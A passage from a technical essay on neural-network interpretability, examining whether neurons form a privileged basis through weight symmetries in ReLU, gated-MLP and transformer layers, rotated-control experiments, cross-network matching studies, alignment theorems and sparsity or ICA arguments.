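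Shalizi's hunch therefore fails, at least in its strong form, for the rewritings in this catalog, which can duplicate or reverse a neuron but cannot replace an essential boundary with a combination of other neurons. Theiss and colleagues don't claim that the catalog is complete, and deeper networks have further redundancies that involve several layers.

Redundant neurons can distort measurements that rotation doesn't change, such as cosine similarity. Suppose two inputs produce the activation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. Adding a neuron that gives 10 for both inputs and has an output weight of zero doesn't change the network's output. But the vectors become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.99.

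Theiss and colleagues calculate how much the similarities between inputs inside a ReLU network can vary while the network's function stays the same. They measure similarity by the inner products of activation vectors, then correlate the resulting table with a fixed reference table, such as one from brain recordings. The range of correlations the network can reach grows with its width, up to a limit that is the same for every function. If the test inputs are affinely independent, as a few high-dimensional images usually are, the correlation with any reference table can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For 10 such inputs, 44 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to reach the full range. They also show that choosing the weights with the smallest norm can remove this freedom.

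Even without extra neurons, rotation invariance is a poor fit for a ReLU layer. The activation vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Multiplying the second neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but lowers the similarity to 0.10. Rotations don't affect cosine similarity, but this layer can't absorb them.

### From one layer to a transformer

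A transformer contains several kinds of internal space, and the weights around each can absorb different changes. The table lists linear changes that preserve the function:

| Place in the network | Changes the weights can absorb | What remains fixed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden layer, ReLU | Reorderings and positive rescalings | Each neuron's axis and sign |
| MLP hidden layer, GELU | Reorderings | Each neuron's axis, sign and scale |
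| Gated MLP hidden layer, SwiGLU | Reorderings and nonzero rescalings | Each neuron's axis |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | Any rotation, once gains are absorbed | Lengths and angles |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm | Rotations that fix the mean direction, once gains are absorbed | Lengths, angles and the mean direction |
| Value-output space of a head | Any invertible matrix | The product of the two weight matrices |
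| Query-key space, no rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix | The product of the two weight matrices |
| Query-key space, rotary encoding | A rotation and a rescaling within each frequency plane | The frequency planes |

#### Gated MLPs

Many current language models use a gated MLP instead of the plain one described earlier. In the common SwiGLU version, two matrices read from the stream, and the layer multiplies their results together entry by entry:

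a = Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

Swish is a smooth function similar to GELU, and ⊙ is the entrywise product. A third matrix, W_down, then maps the vector a back to the stream.

Reordering the neurons leaves the layer's output unchanged if the rows of W_gate and W_up and the columns of W_down are all reordered in the same way. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) proves this symmetry and notes that it does not extend to rotations. The entrywise product would rule out rotations even without Swish, because mixing neurons before the product creates cross terms between one neuron's gate and another's value.

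The network can absorb rescaling only on the W_up side. Multiplying a row of W_up by c and dividing the matching column of W_down by c leaves the function unchanged, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that this holds for any nonzero c. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows that rescaling the gate changes the function, because Swish(cz) does not generally equal c·Swish(z).

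Since c can be negative, the sign of a SwiGLU neuron's activation is arbitrary. A neuron with large positive activations on French text could have large negative ones in another network with identical outputs. Researchers who record only a neuron's highest activations would then collect different examples from the two networks. The gate's value doesn't have this problem, because no rescaling that preserves the outputs changes it.

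#### The residual stream

Suppose we rotate the stream from x to Rx. Every matrix W that reads from the stream becomes WRᵀ, so its output is unchanged, and every matrix V that writes to the stream becomes RV. *ARO* (2026) describes this as a single coupled rotation of all the matrices that touch the stream. The rotation must be the same in every layer because each block adds its output to what earlier blocks have written. By contrast, each attention head or MLP can have its own change of basis.

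The normalization layers prevent us from using just any invertible matrix. RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent language models, divides the stream vector by its root-mean-square size, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. A rotation preserves the vector's size, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. This isn't true in general of a shear or an uneven stretch, because they can change the size.

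The gains act on separate coordinates, but a matrix W always follows them. If Γ is the diagonal matrix of gains, one can replace W with WΓ and set every gain to 1. The architecture stays the same, and the new weights permit any rotation.

LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This gives the direction (1, 1, …, 1) a special role, so Karasan allows only rotations that leave that direction in place. For a stream with thousands of dimensions, this is a small restriction, and it doesn't single out individual coordinates.

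Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, requires the gains to stay as separate parameters, which leaves a much smaller group. A rotation R must then keep RᵀΓR diagonal at every normalization layer. If no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the network, only signed permutations qualify. These reorder the coordinates and can flip the sign of any of them. Sweeney examined five public models and found no two coordinates with the same gains in every layer. With LayerNorm, either all the signs flip or none do.

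The signs matter in practice. Sweeney took an adapter, a small set of added weights that tunes a model for one task, and moved it to a relabeled copy of the model. The adapter's accuracy was 94.5% originally, 94.4% after the move when Sweeney transferred both the order and the signs, and 52.3% when the signs were ignored.

In Sweeney's setup, the gains distinguish the stream's coordinates and so give it a privileged basis, but only if rewritings must keep the stored gains in their original form. Absorbing the gains into the adjacent weights preserves the function just as exactly. Someone studying what the function determines should therefore allow every rotation, while someone moving a list of numbered coordinates between copies of a model should use the smaller group that keeps the gains in their original form.

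A rotation of a 4,096-dimensional stream has about 8.4 million free parameters and can mix every coordinate with every other. Rescaling a ReLU layer involves only one free parameter per neuron and doesn't mix neurons.

#### Attention heads

An attention head multiplies the residual stream by a value matrix, takes a weighted average of the results across tokens, and multiplies the average by an output matrix. The weights in that average are single numbers, so changing the basis before averaging gives the same result as changing it afterward. Multiplying the values by any invertible matrix N therefore leaves the head's output unchanged if N⁻¹ multiplies the output matrix on the side that receives the average.

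Queries and keys have the same freedom if only their inner product matters. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that, under mild conditions, two sets of attention weights compute the same function only if they differ by invertible matrices of these two kinds and a reordering of the heads. The conditions are that each head's query-key and value dimensions are no larger than the stream's, that its weight products have full rank, and that no two heads share a query-key product. We lack such a converse for most of the other sites.

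Most recent models add rotary position encoding, which the theorem doesn't cover. The encoding divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different frequency for each pair. For two tokens a distance Δ apart, the attention score becomes qᵀR(Δ)k. Changing the keys to Mk and the queries to (M⁻¹)ᵀq gives

qᵀM⁻¹R(Δ)Mk

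which equals the original score for every q, k and Δ only if M commutes with all the position rotations. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* works out what is left, which is one rotation and one positive rescaling in each two-dimensional plane. For a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters from 16,384 to 128.

Elhage and his coauthors counted queries and keys among the places with no privileged basis. That needs amending for rotary encoding, which singles out a set of planes, one for each frequency, but leaves the two axes within each plane arbitrary. Changing those axes can change a finding about a single query coordinate, but not a finding about a whole plane.

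When several query heads share one set of keys and values, they must all use the same change of basis, so the model can absorb even fewer changes. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) confirms that simple rescalings of queries against keys, and of values against outputs, still preserve the function exactly in a model that combines shared keys and values with rotary encoding, RMSNorm and SwiGLU.

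### Rotating the nonlinearity as well

There is still a way to rotate an MLP's hidden layer without changing its function, which is to rotate the nonlinearity too. Given a rotation R, define

σ_R(z) = Rσ(Rᵀz)

This function undoes the rotation, applies σ, and rotates the result again. Now multiply the first matrix by R, the second by Rᵀ, and use σ_R in place of σ:

(W₂Rᵀ) σ_R(RW₁x) = W₂RᵀRσ(RᵀRW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

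The output is the same for every input, and the hidden activations are now Rh. In the earlier counterexample, ReLU reduced the rotated pre-activations (−√2, 0) to (0, 0). The new nonlinearity instead rotates them back to (−1, 1), applies ReLU to get (0, 1), and rotates that to about (−0.71, 0.71). The next matrix can then recover (0, 1).

But ReLU can't produce −0.71, and each output of σ_R generally depends on several inputs, so the rotated network has a different architecture. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for bases that make a language model easier to compress, has the same problem with a rotation between the nonlinearity and W_down. This rotation preserves the function, but the weights can't fully absorb it. They can fully absorb a value-output rotation.

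Whether this rescues premise 2 depends on which networks should count as the same model. Karasan's version of the argument allows only changes that fit the architecture, so it excludes σ_R. Someone who cares only about the input-output function can allow σ_R, but would then have no principled reason to stop at rotations. A lookup table with the same outputs would also count as the same model, at least for a finite set of inputs. It has no activation vectors whose angles or subspaces we could compare, so this standard rules out the rotation-invariant measurements along with the neurons.

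If we allow σ_R, the rotation changes the coordinates of the neuron basis, but the basis is still privileged. The new nonlinearity acts separately along n perpendicular directions, the columns of R, and for any σ that isn't a straight line, no other perpendicular axes have this property. Anyone who examined σ_R could use these directions to recover the original neurons. The claim that the layer applies its nonlinearity separately along them is therefore covariant.

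## Are neurons more meaningful than other directions, and do they recur across networks?

The weights around a ReLU layer can't compensate for a rotation of its neurons, so those neurons form a privileged basis. But Elhage and colleagues point out that features often fail to line up with a privileged basis. Only experiments can show whether a trained network's neurons match recognizable concepts better than other directions do, and whether a second network trained from a different random start ends up with the same neurons.

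Many of these experiments use a rotated control. Researchers measure a property along the neuron axes, then randomly rotate the recorded activations and measure it again. Rotation preserves every distance and angle, so a consistent difference between the two results must come from the choice of axes. The rotation applies only to the recorded activations, so the network doesn't have to keep working in the new coordinates.

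### Concepts along neurons and along rotated axes

An early result suggested that neurons are no more meaningful than other directions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated a single neuron, then the images that scored highest along a random direction in the same layer. The images in each set seemed to share recognizable themes.

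That judgment rested on people's impressions of small groups of images. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues replaced it with a count. Their method compares the parts of an image where a unit is most active with the parts that people have labeled with a concept, such as "dog" or "wheel". A unit counts as interpretable if it overlaps enough with one of these concepts. (An image network of this kind applies the same neuron at every position, so each unit produces a map of activations.)

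Bau and colleagues applied the method to the fifth layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, and then rotated the layer's activations in small steps from the neuron basis to a random one. According to Godfrey and colleagues, the number of interpretable units fell as the rotation increased.

A small example shows why this would happen if concepts lay on the neuron axes. Suppose neuron 1 responds to dogs and neuron 2 responds equally strongly to wheels. After a 45-degree rotation, one new coordinate is (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which is high for both dogs and wheels. At most half of its active area can match either label. A random rotation of a whole layer mixes hundreds of neurons, and few of the mixtures will match any single label well.

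The two findings are compatible. The images that score highest along a random direction can have something in common even if few random directions pass a fixed test for a labeled concept. But the number of directions that pass is better evidence about neurons, because it comes from applying the same test to both bases and doesn't depend on someone finding a theme after seeing the images.

Godfrey and colleagues then tested whether the ReLU was responsible, using three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The first was a standard ResNet-50. Its blocks add their output to a running total, much as a transformer's do, but then pass the total through a ReLU. The second was a ResNet-50 trained without that ReLU. The third was a ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function there. In the standard ResNet-50, the share of interpretable units in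 the final block's output fell with rotation, as it had in AlexNet. It stayed about the same in the modified ResNet-50 and rose in the ConvNeXt.

Only the network with a ReLU at the measured layer lost interpretable units, which fits the algebra of permitted basis changes. Godfrey and colleagues take this as support for studying single neurons, but only in layers with suitable activation functions.

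However, the two networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units in any basis, so their counts had little room to fall. Removing the ReLU may also have changed which concepts the network represents, as well as which directions represent them. The low starting count can't explain the rise in the ConvNeXt, though, and Godfrey and colleagues saw a similar rise in a convolutional layer inside a block of the modified ResNet-50. If the axes were no different from random ones, we would expect neither a rise nor a fall. So the symmetry argument explains the fall in the standard network better than it explains the results in the other two.

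Axes can also differ from other directions where there is no nonlinearity. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) found specialized units in vision transformers at layer outputs that have no nonlinearity.

### Moving the nonlinearity

Removing a ReLU changes what a layer can compute, so it's an imprecise test of whether the nonlinearity attracts representations to its axes. A better experiment keeps the nonlinearity but applies it along new directions. The rotated function σ_R does this in theory for an already trained network. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, George Bird trained networks from scratch with similar functions, which apply tanh along chosen directions that rarely match the stored coordinates.

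Bird trained small autoencoders on handwritten digits and on the CIFAR photographs. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short vector and then reconstructs the image from it, and Bird examined these compressed vectors. Bird used no activation function just before the layer holding these vectors, because tanh confines its outputs to a box and could have produced a pattern without any learning. Bird also chose an optimizer and an initial weight distribution that treat all directions alike.

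To look for clustering, Bird takes two of the special directions and turns a unit vector v(θ) through the plane that contains them. At each angle θ, the method records

share(θ) = the fraction of activation vectors whose cosine similarity with v(θ) is at least ε

With ε = 0.9, this is the share of activation vectors within about 26 degrees of v(θ). The share peaks each time v(θ) passes a special direction if activations cluster along those directions, and stays flat if they are spread evenly across all directions.

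In a typical example, with 24 neurons and 48 special directions, few activation vectors fell within the cone before training. After training, the share within the cone rose and fell in step with the special directions. This share varied by around 90% of the test images in some planes and by close to zero in many others, so the activations had clustered along only some of the special directions. In some of Bird's other networks, activations lay away from the special directions. When the nonlinearity acted along axes other than the stored coordinates, Bird found no alignment with those coordinates.

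This is good causal evidence, at least for small networks, because Bird moved the axes of the nonlinearity and the activations followed. It also suggests that neurons attract activations because the nonlinearity acts along their axes, not because of their positions in the computer's list of numbers. The main measurement is of statistical rather than conceptual privilege, though. (Bird did find some units that responded to a single human category when examining subsets of the images.)

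#### A nonlinearity with no axes

One can also remove the special directions without making the network linear. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, uses functions of the form

g(z) = s(‖z‖) z/‖z‖

where ‖z‖ is the length of z and s is a nonlinear function of one number, such as tanh. The function changes the length of the vector but leaves it on the same line through the origin. Because a rotation R preserves length, g(Rz) = Rg(z), so the next matrix can undo any rotation.

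For example, the earlier 45-degree rotation takes (−1, 1) to (−√2, 0). With s = tanh, g maps this to about (−0.89, 0), and rotating back gives (−0.63, 0.63), the same result as applying g directly to (−1, 1).

Bird uses this freedom to simplify trained networks. Consider a network with two hidden layers and no biases, whose output is W₃ g(W₂ g(W₁x)). Any matrix has a singular value decomposition W₂ = RΛQᵀ, in which Λ is diagonal and R and Q are rotations, possibly with a reflection. Substituting this gives

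W₃ g(RΛQᵀ g(W₁x)) = (W₃R) g(Λ g(QᵀW₁x))

The first matrix has absorbed Qᵀ and the third has absorbed R, so the middle matrix is diagonal. Each unit in the first hidden layer feeds exactly one unit in the second, and the network's output is the same as before for every input. Bird can then remove units whose entries in Λ are close to zero, or add new ones, with little or no effect on the function. Applying the procedure to every second matrix in a deep network removes nearly half of its parameters.

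The new units are easier to follow than the old ones, but they aren't the layer's true neurons. Decomposing W₃ instead of W₂ would generally give a different basis for the second hidden layer, and the network would work equally well with either. A French neuron in such a network would be as arbitrary as one in a linear network. The architectural case for neurons therefore depends on nonlinearities that act on each coordinate separately, as in ordinary MLPs, not on nonlinearity in general.

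#### Training toward or away from another network's axes

If a nonlinearity makes some axes more useful than others, a network forced to use other axes should perform worse. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They trained 180 classifiers, 100 based on AlexNet and 80 on a smaller network called MyrtleCNN. Each network learned to classify images while also maximizing or minimizing the neuron-by-neuron similarity between one of its layers and the same layer of a reference network.

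After 20 epochs of training, the networks that had moved toward the reference classified images more accurately than those that had moved away. The difference was significant at every layer (p < 10⁻⁴) and grew with depth. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that privileged axes help a network perform well under constraints such as an elementwise nonlinearity.

The result is consistent with that conclusion, but the axes may not be the cause. The similarity score depends on both the tuning of individual neurons and the geometry of the whole layer, so a network could lower its score by losing a useful arrangement of images. A network trained toward the reference also receives guidance from one that has already learned the task. Training a third group toward a rotated copy of the reference's activations would separate these explanations from an effect of the axes, because the copy has the same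 geometry but different axes.

### Do the same neurons appear in a second network?

A neuron can track a concept in one network and have no counterpart in the next. Such a neuron is still real, but it would tell us little about how other networks solve the same problem. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, were among the first to look for counterparts systematically. They trained several networks and tried matching neurons one to one, then one to several, and finally in groups. Looser kinds of match are still needed, because later comparisons have consistently shown that two networks rarely differ only in the order of their neurons.

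#### Stitching one network to another

Godfrey and colleagues measured how close networks come to this ideal by stitching them together. They took two networks trained from different random starts, connected the early layers of one to the later layers of the other with a map, and trained only that map. The stitching penalty is the average accuracy of the two original networks minus the accuracy of the stitched one.

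If the map can only reorder neurons and rescale them by positive factors, the changes a ReLU layer permits, a low penalty means the second network can use the first one's neurons more or less as they are. The penalty is zero if the networks differ only by such changes. An affine map can instead build each input to the second network from any weighted combination of the first network's neurons.

The experiment used 32 pairs of MyrtleCNN networks with about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Affine maps recovered nearly all of that accuracy. Maps limited to reordering and rescaling cost less than 10 percentage points at every ReLU layer but one. This is a good result for such a restricted map, but the gap between the two kinds of map shows that one network's neurons are often mixtures of the other's. (The search for the best reordering was approximate, so the real gap may be somewhat smaller.)

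To test whether another small family of maps would do as well as reordering and rescaling, Godfrey and colleagues tried affine maps of low rank, which mix neurons freely but pass on only a few dimensions. For a layer with 64 channels, a rank-1 matrix has 127 free parameters, while the reordering and rescaling map has 64 plus a choice of order. The low-rank maps still had higher penalties. This suggests that the neuron axes are special, although a low-rank map also discards information that a reordering keeps. Rotating the first network's activations before the search would have been a more direct control.

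They also repeated the experiment with LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a fixed slope instead of setting them to zero. Penalties were similar for the slopes they tried below 1. This also fits the algebra, since the restriction to reordering and rescaling disappears when the slope is exactly 1 and the function is a straight line.

#### Independent runs do not share one basis

Brown and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion about recurrence, though they agree that the axes matter within a network. They ran a cumulative version of Godfrey and colleagues' rotate-and-retrain test on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy, rotating and freezing one layer after another and retraining the later layers each time. Retraining could not undo the rotations. The damage grew with depth and was similar to the damage from leaving the same layers untrained at random weights.

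To compare separate networks, they reordered the neurons of one to correlate as strongly as possible with those of the other. If X¹ᵢ is the activity of neuron i in the first network and p is a reordering, their score is

max over p of Σᵢ Cov(X¹ᵢ, X²ₚ₍ᵢ₎)

On their scale, a score near 1 would mean the networks had the same neurons in a different order. The score stayed well below 1 and barely changed when they made a ResNet 32 times as wide.

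This was surprising because earlier work had suggested that wide networks learn the same neurons. Researchers had found that they could reorder the neurons of two wide networks, average the weights, and get a third network that performs almost as well. Brown and colleagues conclude that this is weak evidence for shared neurons, because averaging works in wide networks mostly because they tolerate noise better. They found that averaging works better in wide networks than in narrow ones even without reordering, and even when one of the two networks is random.

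They also found that two untrained networks usually had a higher matching score than two trained ones, and took this as evidence against convergence. That conclusion depends on the baseline. Training changes a layer's geometry as well as its axes. If most neurons in an untrained network respond to the same few properties of an image, such as brightness, almost any pairing will correlate well. The comparison shows that training makes neurons harder to match, but not that trained neurons match no better than random directions in the same layers.

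One intervention did produce shared axes. Brown and colleagues trained a network, copied its first few blocks into a second one, froze them, and trained the rest of the second network from a new random start. Copying two blocks was enough to raise the matching score substantially, both in a ConvNeXt trained on CIFAR-10 and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. In the ConvNeXt, copying also made it easier to feed one network's activations into the other without a map between them. In both architectures, each block adds its output to a running total, so the early blocks may set a basis that later ones adopt. If so, neurons recur partly because of a convention that one network can inherit from another and that the task alone doesn't determine.

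#### Matching compared with a rotated control

Neurons in two networks could match far from perfectly and still match better than random directions. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, tested this by gradually rotating one image network's activations and tracking how well its axes matched another's, using a score that can also compare layers of different sizes. The original axes matched at above-chance levels across networks with different random initializations, architectures (ResNet20 or VGG16), and training data (CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100).

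So neurons in separate networks can be far from identical, as Brown and colleagues found, and still be more alike than arbitrarily chosen axes would be.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They found consistent axes between the brains of different individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense, such as vision. Networks gain no biological benefit from recognizing things that matter to people or animals, so biological importance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, an axis shared by a brain and a network may not represent a single concept, because it could respond to the same odd mixture of things in both.

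de Varda and colleagues ran this kind of test on language models. They used 12 models from six families, including three Mamba models, which do not use attention. For each unit in a target system, they found the single most correlated coordinate of a model's residual stream, then measured the correlation on sentences or words they had held back. They repeated this after random rotations of the stream. The targets were other language models, brain scans of people reading sentences, and five sets of linguistic labels or ratings:

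| Target | Average gain in correlation over rotated axes | Comparisons in which the original axes did better |
|---|---|---|
| Units of other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain scans, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain scans, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct endings on made-up words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical versus ungrammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
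| Correct category membership ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Ratings of how people perceive a word's referent | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Ratings of a word's emotional qualities | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The original axes give consistent but small gains. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. Two copies of the same model trained from different random starts matched somewhat better, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their correlation by about as much as it did for other pairs. Sharing an architecture and size therefore made the models more alike without noticeably increasing the advantage of the original axes over rotated ones.

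De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match on training data and tested it on held-out data. The rotated axes matched every target better than the original axes did for all 12 models, by a large margin for linguistic features and other models and a smaller one for brain scans. One rotation fitted to all the linguistic features together did about as well as a separate rotation for each, so the advantage didn't come from tailoring the axes to one feature at a time. They describe the original axes as "partially canonical". They report that the original axes come much closer to the best possible match in image networks and sensory parts of the brain.

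The second comparison is probably more important for someone choosing what to study in a residual stream. Single coordinates there are slightly better than random directions, but a researcher who can search for directions should expect to find much better ones. De Varda and colleagues measured only the stream, so we can't infer from their result how MLP neurons would fare.

### Would a hard enough task force networks to share neurons?

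Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a mathematical reason to expect networks to share neurons. They start from the idea that hard tasks have fewer solutions than easy ones, so two networks that solve the same hard task are more likely to resemble each other. They then prove when this resemblance must extend to individual neurons.

They distinguish two kinds of alignment between networks A and B. The networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map takes A's pre-activations to B's without losing information, and strongly aligned if each coordinate of A matches a coordinate of B up to scale. Only weak alignment permits rotations, so one would expect many pairs of networks to be weakly but not strongly aligned.

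For ReLU networks, weak alignment at two adjacent layers turns out to rule this out. Let z be A's pre-activations at the first layer, and let the affine map E take them to B's, so that B's pre-activations are E(z). Let E′ be the corresponding map at the next layer. Each network reaches its next layer by applying a ReLU, a matrix W and a bias b, so

E′(W_A ReLU(z) + b_A) = W_B ReLU(E(z)) + b_B

1. The left side has a crease, an abrupt change in slope, wherever one of A's neurons crosses zero, provided that the next layer uses the neuron. E′ can't smooth the crease away, because it is affine and loses no information.
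2. The right side can have creases only where one of B's neurons crosses zero.
3. Each boundary zⱼ = 0 must therefore coincide with a boundary E(z)ᵢ = 0. Two affine functions that are zero on the same boundary are multiples of each other, so E(z)ᵢ = αzⱼ for some nonzero α.

Neuron j in network A is therefore the same as neuron i in network B, up to scale and possibly sign. The sign can flip because ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) differ only by a linear term.

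If B's neurons were instead a 45-degree rotation of A's, B's creases would run diagonally through A's coordinates, and no affine map at the next layer could align them with A's axes.

The theorem covers only neurons that the task uses. A ReLU neuron counts as used if some inputs put it above zero and others below, and at least one of its output weights is nonzero. Yamins and Nayebi define m as the smallest number of used neurons that a network of the given architecture needs to solve the task to a chosen accuracy. If A's layer has d neurons, at least a fraction m/d of them must have a match in B. For example, if a layer has 1,000 neurons and the task needs at least 600, at least 60% must match. Widening the layer to 2,000 without making the task harder would reduce the guarantee to 30%, though every neuron that A uses would still have a match.

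#### From the output back to the earlier layers

The theorem assumes, without explaining why, that the networks are weakly aligned at adjacent layers. There is some evidence that they nearly are. Yamins and Nayebi describe an experiment on AlexNet-like networks trained from different random starts. Before each nonlinearity, the networks were close to linearly related. The nonlinearity made the relationship less linear, and the next layer's weights made it close to linear again.

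A second theorem shows that weak alignment at a final layer implies alignment throughout the network. If two networks agree at one layer, and each computes that layer through a nonlinear layer with no redundant units, those units must match. The networks therefore agree one layer earlier, and the argument repeats backward through the network.

The conditions are much stricter than for the first theorem. Every layer involved must be minimal, which means roughly that no two units compute the same function and no group of units cancels out. The theorem can also fail on a set of weights with measure zero. Weights drawn at random would almost never land in this set, but training doesn't draw weights at random and could in principle concentrate them there.

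Real networks agree only approximately, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version that tolerates error. Let e be the mismatch at the final layer, and let θ be how closely two neurons must agree to count as matched, with 1 meaning exactly. At an earlier layer with d neurons, the matched fraction is at least

1 − e²(L₁L₂⋯Lₖ)² / ((1 − θ)²d)

where each L limits how much the mismatch can grow in one step backward. The product can become very large. With ten steps, L = 2 at each, d = 1,000 and θ = 0.9, the bound guarantees nothing unless e is below about 0.003. Networks could match much better than the bound requires, but in deep networks the guarantee may be too weak to explain why they do.

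Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether trained networks meet these conditions, and there is reason to doubt that large ones do. Theiss and colleagues showed that spare neurons can duplicate one another or cancel out without affecting the output, and either arrangement breaks minimality. Results from Brown and colleagues support the same doubt, since making networks wider gave them more spare neurons but brought their axes no closer together. Size alone doesn't settle the question, though, because a language model with far more features to represent than neurons may have few spare neurons.

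The theory is easier to reconcile with partial matches between networks. Godfrey and colleagues could connect networks almost perfectly with affine maps but less well by reordering neurons, as we might expect if the networks were close to weakly aligned and only partly met the other conditions. But the experiments weren't designed to test the theory, and other explanations would also fit the results.

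For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi expect shared axes inside the MLPs, where an elementwise nonlinearity acts, but not in the residual stream. Their argument gives the stream's own coordinates no special role, though it allows an affine map between two models' streams. The small advantage that de Varda and colleagues measured for those coordinates must therefore have another cause.

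## Does sparsity pick out the neuron basis?

Defenders of the neuron basis often appeal to sparsity, which a rotation seems to destroy. But "sparsity" can mean two things. A network is sparse in its coordinates if few neurons are active at a time or few of its weights are nonzero. It is sparse in its features if few features are present at a time, whichever directions represent them. Only coordinate sparsity depends on the choice of axes.

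### Sparsity along the axes

Two common measures of sparsity are the number of nonzero entries and the sum of their absolute values. The activation vector (1, 0) has one active neuron and a sum of 1. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length but two active neurons and a sum of about 1.41, so it is less sparse by both measures. Weights can also become less sparse, because if the next matrix has a row (1, 0), that row must become about (0.71, 0.71) to compensate for the rotation.

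The sparsity can still be recovered after the rotation. In the rotated French and German layer, the two languages give (√2, √2) and (−√2, √2), so the absolute values add up to 2.83 for each language instead of 2. Rotating the axes until this sum is as small as possible recovers the French and German directions, up to order and sign. The claim that activity is sparse along some set of perpendicular directions is therefore covariant, while the claim that it is sparse along the coordinate axes is not.

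In the residual stream, the sparsest directions need not be the trained coordinates. Engineers can speed up a language model by skipping the near-zero entries of its activation vectors. *La RoSA* (2025) rotates the inputs to each attention and MLP block to make this easier. It absorbs the rotations into the weights and uses adapters in the stream so that each layer can have its own rotation. *RoShift* (2026) chooses its axes by how much each one contributes to the next layer's output, because a direction in which activations barely vary can still matter if the weights amplify it. These rotations would gain nothing if the trained coordinates were already the best ones for skipping entries.

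Coordinate sparsity is also less clear-cut in modern MLPs that don't use ReLU. *La RoSA* points out that language models without ReLU have very few activations that are exactly zero, so a claim that few of their neurons are active depends on the cutoff for "active" as well as on the axes.

### When the data fix the directions

Independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method for separating mixed signals, shows how data can single out directions without any help from the architecture. Suppose a layer's activations are

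h = As

where the entries of s, called sources, are statistically independent, and A is an unknown invertible matrix. Each column of A is the direction in which one source appears. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) applies the classical theorem to concepts in a network's activations. If every source varies and at most one is Gaussian, any linear map that turns h into independent components must return the original sources, up to order and scale. (The scale can be negative, so signs are arbitrary too.)

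One can see why with kurtosis, which researchers also use as a test for a privileged basis. For a variable X with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

kurt(X) = E[(X − μ)⁴]/σ⁴ − 3

This is 0 for a Gaussian and 3 for a Laplace distribution, a peaked, heavy-tailed distribution that often serves as a model of sparse signals. Give every source a variance of 1, and mix them using the entries of a unit vector w. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, derives

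kurt(w·s) = Σⱼ wⱼ⁴ kurt(sⱼ)

An equal mixture of two Laplace sources has a kurtosis of 3(¼ + ¼) = 1.5, and an equal mixture of 100 has a kurtosis of 0.03. The squares of w's entries add up to 1, so their fourth powers add up to less than 1 unless w has only one nonzero entry. So if at least one source has nonzero kurtosis, the direction with the most extreme kurtosis is a single source. The full theorem doesn't need this condition, so it also covers non-Gaussian sources with zero kurtosis.

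The method fails completely with Gaussian sources. If s consists of independent Gaussians with equal variance, so does Rs for any rotation R, and the data can't distinguish the two. This is the rotation problem in factor analysis that Shalizi compared to linear networks. Classical factor analysis also assumes independent factors, so *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) attributes ICA's success to the non-Gaussian sources and calls its name slightly misleading. Sparse sources work well because they are far from Gaussian, but sparsity isn't required. Uniformly distributed sources, which aren't sparse, would also work.

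The directions that ICA finds meet even the stricter version of the invariance standard. If someone rewrites the network so that h becomes Bh, for any invertible matrix B, then

Bh = (BA)s

ICA now returns the columns of BA, which are the old directions transformed by B, and the sources are unchanged. However, the theorem does not guarantee that these directions lie on the neuron axes. They do so only if each column of A has a single nonzero entry.

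The assumption of independence is the hardest to defend for a language model. A text about Wimbledon is usually also about tennis. French and German break the assumption as well, because a sentence in one is rarely in the other. (Minimizing the sum of absolute values found both directions anyway, since it relies on sparsity rather than independence.)

### More features than neurons

This version of ICA also requires as many dimensions as sources. A layer with 3,000 neurons can give at most 3,000 features their own neuron, and a language model probably needs to represent far more than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed that networks do this through superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by assigning them directions that aren't all perpendicular.

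For example, two dimensions can hold three features at 120-degree angles:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

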